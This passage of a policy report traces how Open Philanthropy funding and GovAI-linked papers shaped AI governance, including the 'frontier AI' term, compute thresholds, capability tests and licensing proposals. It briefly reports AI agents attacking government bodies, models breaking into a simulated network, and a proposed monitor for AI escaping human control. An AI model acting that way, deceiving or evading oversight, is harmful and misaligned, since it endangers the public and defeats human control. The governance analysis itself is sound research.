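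According to its grant list, Open Philanthropy later gave $5,423,018 to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative, more than any single grant it is known to have made to GovAI. Trager moved from GovAI to the Oxford initiative. Researchers could therefore leave one organisation for another with the same funder, and a government that consulted both would hear from two groups that Open Philanthropy had funded.

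### The funder's staff and the papers

Open Philanthropy's employees also had a small visible part in the papers. Toner worked there when she co-wrote the 2018 report. Open Philanthropy's grant record *UCLA School of Law* names her as the investigator for a grant of $1,536,222 in May 2017, which supported a fellowship, research and meetings on AI governance. She was therefore assessing grants in the field while co-writing a report with people whose institutions her employer funded.

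Acknowledgements from 2023 include Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Authors commonly thank people for a conversation or a few comments on a draft, so the acknowledgements show that the funder's staff had some contact with the project, but not that they approved the text. Ajeya Cotra's seat on GovAI's advisory board was a more regular channel between funder and grantee.

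### Company money and the DeepMind post

GovAI had a stricter policy on money from companies than on employing people who worked for them. When it relaunched, it published principles on conflicts of interest and wrote on the EA Forum, "We do not currently accept funding from private companies." It also promised to refuse any donation it believed might compromise the independence or accuracy of its work.

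The reader who had objected to Dafoe's dual role welcomed these rules but wanted them to go further. A ban that applied only "currently" allowed for company money later, and the reader thought that hoping for such money could itself create a conflict. The reader also assumed that "private companies" included those with publicly traded shares, such as Alphabet, and asked GovAI to confirm this. Finally, the reader suggested that the whole board should have to approve money from any source outside effective altruism. That rule would have guarded against corporate influence but made GovAI more dependent on its existing donors.

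The original objection was that regulation could affect Alphabet's share price, so an employee of its subsidiary had a conflict of interest over anything GovAI did about regulation, including deciding not to study it. The reader at first wrote that Alphabet was legally obliged to try to maximise its share price, but withdrew this in January 2022 as "somewhere between inaccurate and wrong" and stood by the rest. The objection does not depend on the legal claim, because Dafoe had an ordinary interest in his employer's success.

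GovAI agreed that it had to manage such conflicts. It replied that most of its research so far had been fairly basic and its policy work "fairly (small c) conservative", and that it had seldom taken a position on whether there should be more or less regulation. It gave a ranking of AI companies by how responsibly they behaved as an example of a case for recusal. It added that it did not expect to employ or closely manage most of the people who worked with it.

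Recusal works when a leader can step aside from a specific decision. It does much less about topics that nobody proposes because they would be awkward for the leader's employer. GovAI later led a paper that discussed licensing AI companies, so Dafoe's job did not keep it from writing about regulation. It is harder to tell whether GovAI would have studied different kinds of regulation without him.

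The policy on donations also does not cover the frontier labs' main contribution to the papers, their employees' time. Most of the people who wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* were lab employees, and lab employees did much of the writing of *Frontier AI Regulation*. GovAI could refuse all company money and still produce papers for which companies had paid for much of the work. Grant databases do not record this work, so the philanthropists' share of the cost looks larger in them than it was.

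### What the money explains

There is strong evidence that Open Philanthropy's funding made GovAI's part in the papers possible. Open Philanthropy supported Dafoe's team at Yale and Oxford, and its two-year grant of December 2021 covered most of the period when GovAI worked on the 2023 papers. It met more than half of GovAI's costs, so GovAI probably could not have kept its staff without it unless another donor had replaced that money.

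The evidence is weaker for the papers as a whole. The workshop behind the 2018 report took place in February 2017, a month before Open Philanthropy announced its general grant to FHI, so the grant is more likely to have funded the writing than the workshop. OpenAI and Cambridge led the 2020 report and DeepMind led two of the 2023 papers, and all three could pay their own staff.

Funders also influenced which questions people studied, mainly by choosing whom to support. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy concentrated on "transformative AI", which he defined as software that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. He wanted above all to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and noted that relatively few people in AI governance shared this focus. A researcher studying biased hiring software, for example, would have had more trouble getting a grant from this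 programme unless the work also seemed likely to help with much more powerful systems.

Muehlhauser was also open about wanting research to affect policy. His model was a study of the security of Soviet nuclear weapons that two American foundations funded in 1991. The president of one, the Carnegie foundation, arranged for the study's authors to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which one of the authors helped draft, to secure and dismantle the weapons. Muehlhauser added that he was not comparing AI to loose nuclear weapons or calling for urgent arms control.

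Two smaller grants were for particular subjects. The workshop grant of September 2022 brought together specialists in chips, large models and governance to discuss ways of governing computing power that could reduce existential risk from AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2026). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* came out 17 months later, but the grant record doesn't connect it to the workshop. EA Funds gave Noemi Dreksler of GovAI $231,608 for two years of public and expert surveys, according to the ARM Fund. Dreksler was the second author of GovAI's 2023 survey, which this grant may have supported.

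In both cases GovAI's researchers may have had the idea first and then looked for money. Dafoe had chosen his subject before Open Philanthropy funded it, since he started the Yale group in 2016 and the first grant came in July 2017. Most of the later money was general support, which leaves the choice of projects largely to the recipient.

The records do not support the claim that funders shaped the papers' conclusions. No grant page contains a request for GovAI to argue for licensing, compute thresholds or any other policy. In late 2020 Muehlhauser did not know whether tighter regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for example by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. He gave this uncertainty as a reason for funding GovAI, whose research might help determine which policies were worth supporting.

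He gave an example of why such doubts mattered to a funder. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 each. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 20 units, at $50,000 each. A funder who reasons this way has reason to pay for research before backing a particular law. But Open Philanthropy may have become more confident about regulation by 2023, so the post is better evidence about its early grants than its later ones.

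GovAI's dependence on one donor could still have affected its conclusions, even if the donor gave no instructions. It received new grants from Open Philanthropy every year from 2020 to 2025, and its researchers knew they would need more. They might have avoided criticising the funder's priorities, or they might have shared them from the start, since Open Philanthropy looked for people with similar concerns. The grant records would be the same in either case, so telling the two apart would take drafts, correspondence or accounts from the people involved.

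## How far the ideas reached laws and government policy

Several ideas from the cross-sector papers appear in later laws and official documents, sometimes in almost the same words. The closest matches date from autumn 2023, when the British government adopted the term "frontier AI" and the US government set a compute threshold, the number of training operations above which legal requirements apply to a model.

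An official text can resemble a paper without having been influenced by it. The evidence for influence depends on whether the paper came before the official text, whether the text cites the paper, whether someone from the GovAI network helped write the text, and whether something else explains the idea equally well. The table applies three of these tests to four ideas. Citations are a less useful test because laws rarely name the research behind them.

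| Idea | Did a paper come first? | Did people from the network hold related official roles? | Main rival explanation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The term "frontier AI" | Yes, for the 2023 taskforce's definition | Yes, as advisers to the taskforce | Companies' own use of the term | In British policy and in California and New York law |
| Compute thresholds | Yes, for the American figure | None known in the US; advisers in the EU after the law passed | Sam Altman's testimony; bargaining in the EU | Revoked federally; in force in California and the EU |
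| Tests for dangerous capabilities | No, testing had already begun | Yes, several | Labs' existing practice | Routine in Britain; part of EU law |
| Licensing | No, Altman proposed it earlier | None known | Altman's testimony; later AI incidents | Not law; proposed in the US Senate |

### The term "frontier AI"

Shevlane and colleagues wrote about "frontier" models in May 2023. Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues reserved the term for models that could threaten public safety. They avoided the phrase "general-purpose AI" because the draft EU AI Act used it for a broader group of systems.

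The British government was using a different term, "foundation model", at the time. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and in June it chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce, which would carry out "vital AI safety research", according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Britain had decided to pay for safety research before the July paper came out.

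The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023. In its first progress report, it gave the risks that more capable systems might bring as the reason for the change (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). A minister told the UK Parliament that the new name reflected the taskforce's role in evaluating risk "at the frontier of AI".

The technology news site UKTN published the taskforce's definition in *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023). The definition covered "highly capable foundation models" that could have "dangerous capabilities" sufficient to severely threaten "public safety and global security". The July paper used all three phrases in the same order, and only a few connecting words differ. This is strong evidence that the paper's language reached the British government within two months, although the progress report mentions neither the paper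 nor GovAI.

The government soon replaced this definition. For the international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, it defined frontier AI as very capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the abilities of the best existing ones. A model now counted as frontier AI if it was advanced, whether or not it might be dangerous. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) attributes the definition to unnamed "civil society and corporate actors", although its glossary credits Stanford University for "foundation model".

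The new wording is closer to an industry definition. When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, they defined frontier models as large models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing ones and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Anderljung and colleagues had also suggested that regulators begin with models that advance the state of the art, so the government may have drawn on both.

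The summit's scope also differed from the paper's. A diagram in the UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, a discussion paper for the summit, includes some specialised systems, such as models for bioengineering. Anderljung and colleagues had left these to other laws. The summit focused on misuse of AI and loss of control over it, and the government left bias, misinformation and job losses to other national and international processes. Anderljung and colleagues had also treated frontier regulation as part of a wider set of policies and called for urgent action on the risks of existing systems.

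The law firm Bristows wrote at the time, in *The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, that "much of the Summit's focus" drew on the July paper. It named OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft among the organisations behind the paper, which suggests that outsiders associated the idea with companies at least as much as with GovAI. Bristows was commenting on public documents, so its view is weaker evidence of the paper's influence than the matching definitions.

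At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *From Principles to Rules* (2024) that the commitments used a slightly altered version of the Bletchley definition. They adopted this definition themselves, although Schuett, Anderljung and others had used a different one in a paper a year earlier. The nine safety practices they analysed have the same headings as guidance that the British government published in October 2023, so by then GovAI's researchers were taking language from the government as well as supplying it.

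*From Principles to Rules* cites a 2024 article by Gina Helfrich that urges people to reject the term "frontier AI". American state legislators kept the word "frontier" but changed its meaning again. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It separately defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also regulates "frontier" developers.

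The state laws therefore share a term with the 2023 paper but no longer define it the same way. California also had more recent advice. After vetoing an earlier bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked experts including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford to report on frontier AI policy, and Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, presented the bill as following their recommendations.

### Compute thresholds

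President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, less than four months after *Frontier AI Regulation* came out. The order required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same number that Anderljung and colleagues had given as a simple option. It adopted the paper's proposal for reporting but not its proposal for licensing, so companies had to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results, but did not need permission to train or release a model.

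The order also described the dangers in similar terms. The table compares its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" with passages in the paper.

| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Executive order, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Allowing "a non-expert to design and synthesize" biological or chemical weapons | Making it easier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" such weapons, and nuclear or radiological ones |
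| Hacking | Automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" | Automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
| Loss of control | Evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation" | Evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation" |
| Disinformation | Highly persuasive messages written for individuals | Not in the definition |

The first two similarities may instead have come from the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies agreed with the White House on 21 July 2023, which already mentioned lower barriers to weapons development and help with finding software vulnerabilities. The phrase about deception is more distinctive. Given that phrase and the matching number, whoever drafted the definition had probably read the paper or worked from a text based on it. The White House did not publish the drafters' names, so it is unclear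 whether anyone connected to GovAI took part.

Another part of the definition comes from Stanford. The order covers models that are "trained on broad data" and generally use self-supervision, which means learning from data that people have not labelled. Anderljung and colleagues quoted almost the same words from the Stanford researchers who introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021. The order seems to combine Stanford's description of these models with a description of their dangers close to the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

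The order also set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a kind of specialised system that the paper had excluded. The 2024 report on computing power by Sastry and colleagues cannot be the source of either threshold, since it came out more than three months after the order, but some of its ideas were already public. *From Principles to Rules* cites an October 2023 paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who was at GovAI, on having cloud companies check who their largest customers are.

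The EU's AI Act set a lower threshold than the American one. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if developers used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, so the European threshold covered a model already on the market, while the American one applied only to models larger than any that existed. Under the Act, developers can also argue that a model above the threshold does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can decide that a model below it does.

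GovAI's influence on the European threshold is harder to show. The EU was already debating rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released, and the European Parliament voted for duties on foundation models in June 2023, a month before the July paper. That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models, partly to protect European developers. The negotiators compromised by putting light duties on most developers and heavier ones on those whose models were above the threshold. This bargaining explains the two levels of regulation at least as well as the paper does, but not why the negotiators chose to measure computing power.

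President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the American figure of 10^26 remains in the California and New York laws, and the European threshold has applied since August 2025. In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that combined the 10^26 threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues had also warned against relying on computing power alone.

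### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The British government put testing at the centre of its policy on advanced AI. The Frontier AI Taskforce argued that a neutral body had to do the tests, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues had proposed outside audits as well as tests by developers. By then, the Alignment Research Center had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

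At least five people named in the taskforce's progress report had signed one or more of the cross-sector papers, though the report does not list GovAI as a partner. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had co-written the model evaluation paper, were among the first seven members of the taskforce's advisory board. Christiano had also founded the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team became one of the taskforce's partners. Divya Siddarth, who had co-written the same paper, was to join on secondment to develop tests of AI's effects on society. David Krueger and Heidy Khlaaf, who had signed the 2020 report on trustworthy AI, were helping the taskforce.

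Other members of the advisory board were security officials and a family doctor, and the government recruited researchers from several companies and research groups. It had little expertise of its own at first; Hogarth wrote that when he arrived in June, the technology ministry employed one specialist in frontier AI, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar later co-wrote papers with GovAI's researchers, and by November 2025 he worked on policy at Anthropic, according to GovAI. In a field this small, almost any expert taskforce would have included people who had written papers together. The number of people from GovAI's network is therefore better evidence that the network had access to government than that it pushed others out.

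The summit discussion paper cites Shevlane and colleagues on the limits of evaluation, the 2020 paper on cooperative AI, and several other works by Dafoe and Korinek. But it also cites a much wider range of research, including Abeba Birhane's work on discrimination and economic studies of automation by David Autor and Daron Acemoglu.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, which put its work on "a permanent footing", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Jade Leung, later the institute's chief technology officer, had organised the workshop on dangerous capabilities behind Shevlane and colleagues' paper. Her career is the most direct link between any of these ideas and a public body, but it does not show that the paper led the government to create the institute. The institute had been testing models for some time before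 it had its 2025 leadership.

The tests soon gave officials results they could use. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models the institute had tested since November 2023. The best ones completed about half of the apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from just over 10% in early 2024, and in some areas performance was doubling every eight months. Models have since gone well beyond that level. In December 2026 the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help.

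European law also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. In Britain, by contrast, the institute depends on companies' cooperation. A minister, Kanishka Narayan, was still resisting calls for a bill in October 2026, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* for the news site openDemocracy. Narayan argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop an advanced language model in Britain. John Buyers, a technology lawyer, said this overstated the law, because a company that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit but usually commits no crime.

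### Licensing

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for licensing before *Frontier AI Regulation* did. On 16 May 2023, he told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain level of ability and be able to revoke the licences. He said the amount of computing power would be the easiest way to define the threshold, though perhaps not the best.

Altman's testimony came seven weeks before the paper and reached far more politicians, so it better explains the early interest in licensing. The two explanations overlap, though, because two of the paper's main writers worked for OpenAI and were probably working on the paper when Altman spoke. Either the testimony or the paper could have drawn on the other, or both could have drawn on discussions inside the company.

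In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose AI. Congress never passed the proposal. Researchers were also divided over licensing. *From Principles to Rules* cites work on the legal basis for licensing and a study by Neel Guha and others of whether governments could carry out licensing, registration, disclosure and auditing in practice.

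GovAI's researchers put less emphasis on licensing in 2024. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues recommended that governments start with broad legal principles, closely supervise how companies follow them, and add detailed rules later. They reasoned that nobody yet understood the risks well, that safety methods were changing quickly, and that regulators were better able to judge a company's practices than to design them. They conceded that more detailed rules might be better if these assumptions were wrong.

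Altman also changed his position, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead. By then the Trump administration had withdrawn even the reporting rules in Biden's order. The EU had not adopted licensing either. A developer must notify the Commission when a model passes the threshold, but does not need approval to release the model.

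The idea returned to Congress in late 2026. According to a December 2026 article in *Transformer*, a publication on AI policy, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It was one of three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, none of which had become law.

Recent events explain this return better than a 2023 paper does. Breese describes growing pressure on the British government after reports that agents from American frontier labs had attacked government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of failing to act responsibly, added to the pressure. The same incidents gave American senators an obvious reason to reconsider approval before release.

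### Official posts and advice

GovAI reports several roles in official work, most importantly in the EU. The AI Act set general duties for developers of the most capable models, and the Commission then organised a code of practice to explain how companies could meet them. According to GovAI, Anderljung was a vice-chair for the part on models with systemic risk. The Commission's September 2024 list of chairs confirms this, naming Anderljung as one of two vice-chairs of a working group on companies' internal risk management, under Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

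The post gave Anderljung real but limited influence over the text. He was one of 13 chairs and vice-chairs, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part in the wider process. Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, with Rajkumar as one of its vice-chairs. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright. EU legislators had already decided which models to cover and which duties to impose, so the drafters mainly affected how companies would carry out those duties.

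The Commission published the code in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. The duties in the AI Act apply either way, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. GovAI also gave the Commission's Joint Research Centre expert opinions on the scope of the AI Act.

GovAI also says that staff went on secondment to the British technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, and that two people supported the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit. Its reports do not name the people or the official documents they worked on. These posts gave GovAI's staff access to officials, but they are weak evidence that GovAI changed any particular policy. Schuett led an expert survey with the OECD on when an AI system becomes too risky. Respondents generally agreed that several kinds of organisation should help to set such limits, which does not support leaving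 the decision to companies or to GovAI and its associates.

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) gives some independent evidence about whom British officials consulted. It thanks 50 people by name, at least five of whom had signed one of the cross-sector papers: Shahar Avin, Haydn Belfield, Lewis Ho, Anton Korinek and Charlotte Stix. Only Korinek was listed under GovAI, while seven people worked for Google DeepMind. The list also includes doctors, engineers, lawyers and scholars of technology and society.

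The officials noted that many experts who expected human-level AI to arrive soon also had a commercial interest in it, and that competition for investors and users was very likely to affect what company leaders said. They wrote that the evidence could not rule out a threat to humanity's existence, but that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely. Their possible measures included compulsory reports on large training runs and compulsory safety assessments, but the document states on its first page that it is not government policy.

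GovAI had a visible but modest part in the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at the Bletchley summit. In the 2026 edition, Sam Manning of GovAI is one of 24 people in the main writing group. GovAI is one of about 30 civil society reviewers, and Anderljung, Dafoe and Garfinkel are among the informal reviewers. Stephen Clare, one of the two lead writers, joined GovAI as a research manager in 2024 but listed himself as independent. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the advisory panel, which makes it harder for any one group to control the contents.

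The 2026 edition concentrates on new risks from the most capable systems and no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental effects. The editors narrowed the scope after wide consultation, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a United Nations panel. The report still discusses jobs and human autonomy. It may affect which risks officials notice, but it does not recommend thresholds, licences or any other policy.

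In the United States, GovAI answered three requests for information from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and took part in its AI safety consortium. The consortium had more than 200 members, so membership is weak evidence of influence. In its report for 2024, GovAI said it spent less time on American policymakers than on those elsewhere.

Some of GovAI's advice had no visible result. In October 2024, GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience held a workshop on a planned British bill on frontier AI. In 2025, GovAI researchers proposed a flexible regulator for advanced AI in Britain. Britain had neither a frontier AI law nor such a regulator in October 2026, when Narayan rejected doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

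### Other explanations for the spread of these ideas

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 explains the timing of government action better than the papers do. Millions of people had used the chatbot within months. By the time the July paper appeared, the White House had met the heads of leading AI companies, Britain had funded its taskforce and announced a summit, and the European Parliament had voted for rules on foundation models. *From Principles to Rules* itself dates Britain's turn towards frontier AI to early 2023. Governments would probably have acted without GovAI, but they might have chosen different definitions and numbers.

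Company lobbying explains some decisions about how strict to make the rules. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had urged EU officials not to automatically treat general-purpose systems as high-risk, while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. A company can support rules for future models and resist costly ones for its current products. The American threshold suited that position, since no existing model reached it. This does not prove that OpenAI employees proposed the number for commercial reasons, and the July paper's aim of regulating before dangerous models existed was also a reason to set the threshold high.

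Some of the official vocabulary probably came from Stanford's researchers. The British taskforce's original name included "foundation model", and the definitions in Biden's order and SB 53 use the term. Researchers in and around GovAI used it too, and Anderljung and colleagues thanked Bommasani for comments on their paper. Officials were therefore drawing on two groups of researchers who read each other's work. Stanford had more influence on how officials described the technology, while *Frontier AI Regulation* had more influence on how they first described its dangers.

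Senior scientists' warnings made these dangers politically important. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. It also asked governments to track highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power, and to support auditing and certification. In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks. Later that month he, Bengio and the heads of three frontier labs signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

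These warnings reached the public before the July paper and attracted much more attention. Bengio signed both the open letter and the statement, and co-wrote three of the cross-sector papers. The letter called for oversight of computing power but did not specify how much should trigger it. *Frontier AI Regulation* gave a figure for that threshold, which American officials could put into an order within four months.

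## What interviews and journalism found about concentrated influence

Title pages, grant records and laws contain little about private conversations, so researchers and reporters have interviewed people and followed their activities. Most of their findings concern AI companies, effective altruism or other organisations that Open Philanthropy funds, and far fewer concern GovAI itself.

### Studies of the AI safety community

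In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published a study in *First Monday* of the "epistemic culture" of AI safety, meaning the habits the field uses to produce knowledge and decide what to believe. Tech Policy Press describes Ahmed as a postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, Los Angeles. The researchers examined online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one community with shared values and methods.

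Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who joins a campus reading group, follows the AI safety community's forums and keeps reading them after taking a job building language models. The student brings the community's assumptions into the company without anyone directing it. This helps explain how people at GovAI, OpenAI and DeepMind could start a paper with similar views of the problem. But the study did not examine other communities in depth, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than AI ethics, or more successful with governments.

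Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the community back to FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit founded in 2000. People at these two institutes wrote most of the early influential articles on AI risk, and researchers still use their vocabulary, including the term "alignment". Open Philanthropy later became the main grantmaker. Campos and Schiff write that its money let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" in many ways, including fellowships, conferences and new organisations. They also cite Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture".

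Yet Campos and Schiff describe serious disagreements inside the community. Some members think OpenAI and Anthropic take the risks more seriously than other companies do, while others blame them for speeding up a dangerous technology. Members also disagree about Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI. Critics say it helped OpenAI accelerate AI progress, while defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say over safety. Another dispute is whether to pause the development of advanced AI or use better language models to do safety research. Officials who consulted this community would therefore hear conflicting advice, but they would be less likely to hear that extreme risks deserve lower priority than other problems.

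The community also has its own ways of checking research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built a separate intellectual system that avoided some of academia's faults but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Campos and Schiff give the example of research forums without formal peer review. They add that the field had few established courses or credentials when it began, so funders had to support people without the usual evidence of ability. A small group of funders had unusual power to decide who became an expert.

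Some people who want this money have similar worries about it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) proposes an institution that would search public information for signs that AI systems were escaping human control. It identifies foundations concerned with the long-term future as the most natural funders, but warns that they are not democratically accountable or ideologically neutral. An institution that depended on them would face pressure to describe risks in ways familiar to them, and could lose its funding if their priorities changed. GovAI has had similar funders. However, the paper's argument is about incentives, and it gives no example of GovAI changing a conclusion to please a donor.

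### Interviews about company influence

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts how companies influence American rules for general-purpose AI. Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was with a current congressional staffer, one with a former staffer, five with researchers, and ten with people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four interviews in Europe. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company developing general-purpose AI.

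Wei and colleagues studied regulatory capture, which they define as industry influence causing a policy that harms the public interest. Neither good advice from a company nor a bad law that companies had no part in counts as capture. The table shows the forms of influence that interviewees mentioned most.

| Form of influence | Interviews | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 of 17 | Holding workshops where officials learn which AI risks matter |
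| Direct advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with legislators |
| Influence through academics | 10 | Funding laboratories or promoting researchers with helpful views |
| Control of information | 9 | Withholding details of how a company built its model |

Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about their influence. They mainly feared that it would lead to weak rules or none. In public debate, critics more often accused large companies of wanting strict rules to keep out competitors, but only three interviewees discussed attempts to affect competition. One, an economist, thought regulation could hardly create a barrier to entry when a training run might already cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer disagreed, saying that large companies might want the law to require what they already did so that competitors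 would face the same costs.

Some of the findings apply to the cross-sector papers. A think-tank executive in Europe told Wei that the most important stage may come before anyone drafts a law, because the early framing determines what the draft looks like. *Frontier AI Regulation* appeared at that stage in the United States. Compute thresholds can strengthen or weaken a law, depending on how high they are set. Interviewees also described companies trying to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its compute thresholds, so that fewer models would count as advanced.

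The sample was small, and the team found some interviewees through people they knew. The counts show what these experts thought in early 2024 rather than how often each practice occurred. Wei and colleagues studied only harmful influence by companies, not whether philanthropists or GovAI had too much influence. The study also had ties to the same network, since Wei and colleagues did the work at RAND, a research organisation that Open Philanthropy funds, and thanked GovAI's Markus Anderljung for conversations or feedback. Nothing suggests that these ties affected the results, but they show how hard it is to find specialists on this subject who are unconnected to the people involved.

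Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead of interviews. They listed 27 ways companies can capture regulation and found 249 instances in 100 articles, 75 of them from Reuters. The most common types were efforts to shape public debate and efforts to avoid or reinterpret existing laws, often accompanied by the claim that regulation stifles innovation. The study covers only events that journalists chose to report, and Birhane and colleagues write that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. It also cannot show whether companies or philanthropists have more influence.

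### Reporting from London

In 2023 Politico published Laurie Clarke's article "How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans". The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, cites it to support the view that fears about existential risk have often "eclipsed" present harms in policy debates. That October, Politico also reported that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" British efforts to regulate advanced AI.

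*Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the British campaign group The Citizens, examined the members of the Frontier AI Taskforce. It concluded that the taskforce was "riddled with conflicts of interest" involving technology companies and government, and that several members were effective altruists. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) presents the findings more cautiously, as a risk that private interests would have undue influence. Both rely on people's backgrounds, which can reveal a conflict of interest but not what someone did about it. Given the taskforce's mix of members, it is safer to say that the network was well represented than that it dominated.

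Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, gave a different explanation the week after the summit. He told a UK Parliament committee that extraordinary investment over 18 months had increased public and political interest in AI, and that very powerful systems already existed when the Prime Minister decided to hold the summit. As an organiser, Clifford had reason to defend the decision. But ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) also describes policymakers' "state of panic" in June 2023, after hundreds of scientists and executives signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

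Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, note that the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, echoed the same statement in a speech to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety, which did this work, had received a large grant from Open Philanthropy the year before. Open Philanthropy also funded GovAI, but anyone who treats the whole network as one body would credit GovAI with influence that the Center for AI Safety had.

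UKTN (2025) later reported a more direct connection between GovAI and the British government. Jade Leung, who became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025, had been GovAI's head of research and partnerships for almost three years before she joined OpenAI in 2021. Her appointment put her in regular contact with the Prime Minister, but it came two years after the main cross-sector papers.

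### Reporting from Washington

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an article about the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and pays their salaries while they work in government or at think tanks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023) described Horizon's aim as bridging the gap between policy and new technology through placements of one or two years.

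Politico found that Open Philanthropy's money paid the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators leading work on AI for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who proposed licensing AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

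The article does not mention GovAI, but it discusses Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who signed two of the cross-sector papers and later argued for licensing. The table lists what Politico reported about each organisation and how its representatives replied.

| Organisation | What Politico reported | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | It placed fellows in offices that were writing AI laws | The fellowship has no particular policy goals and does not screen for belief in long-term risks |
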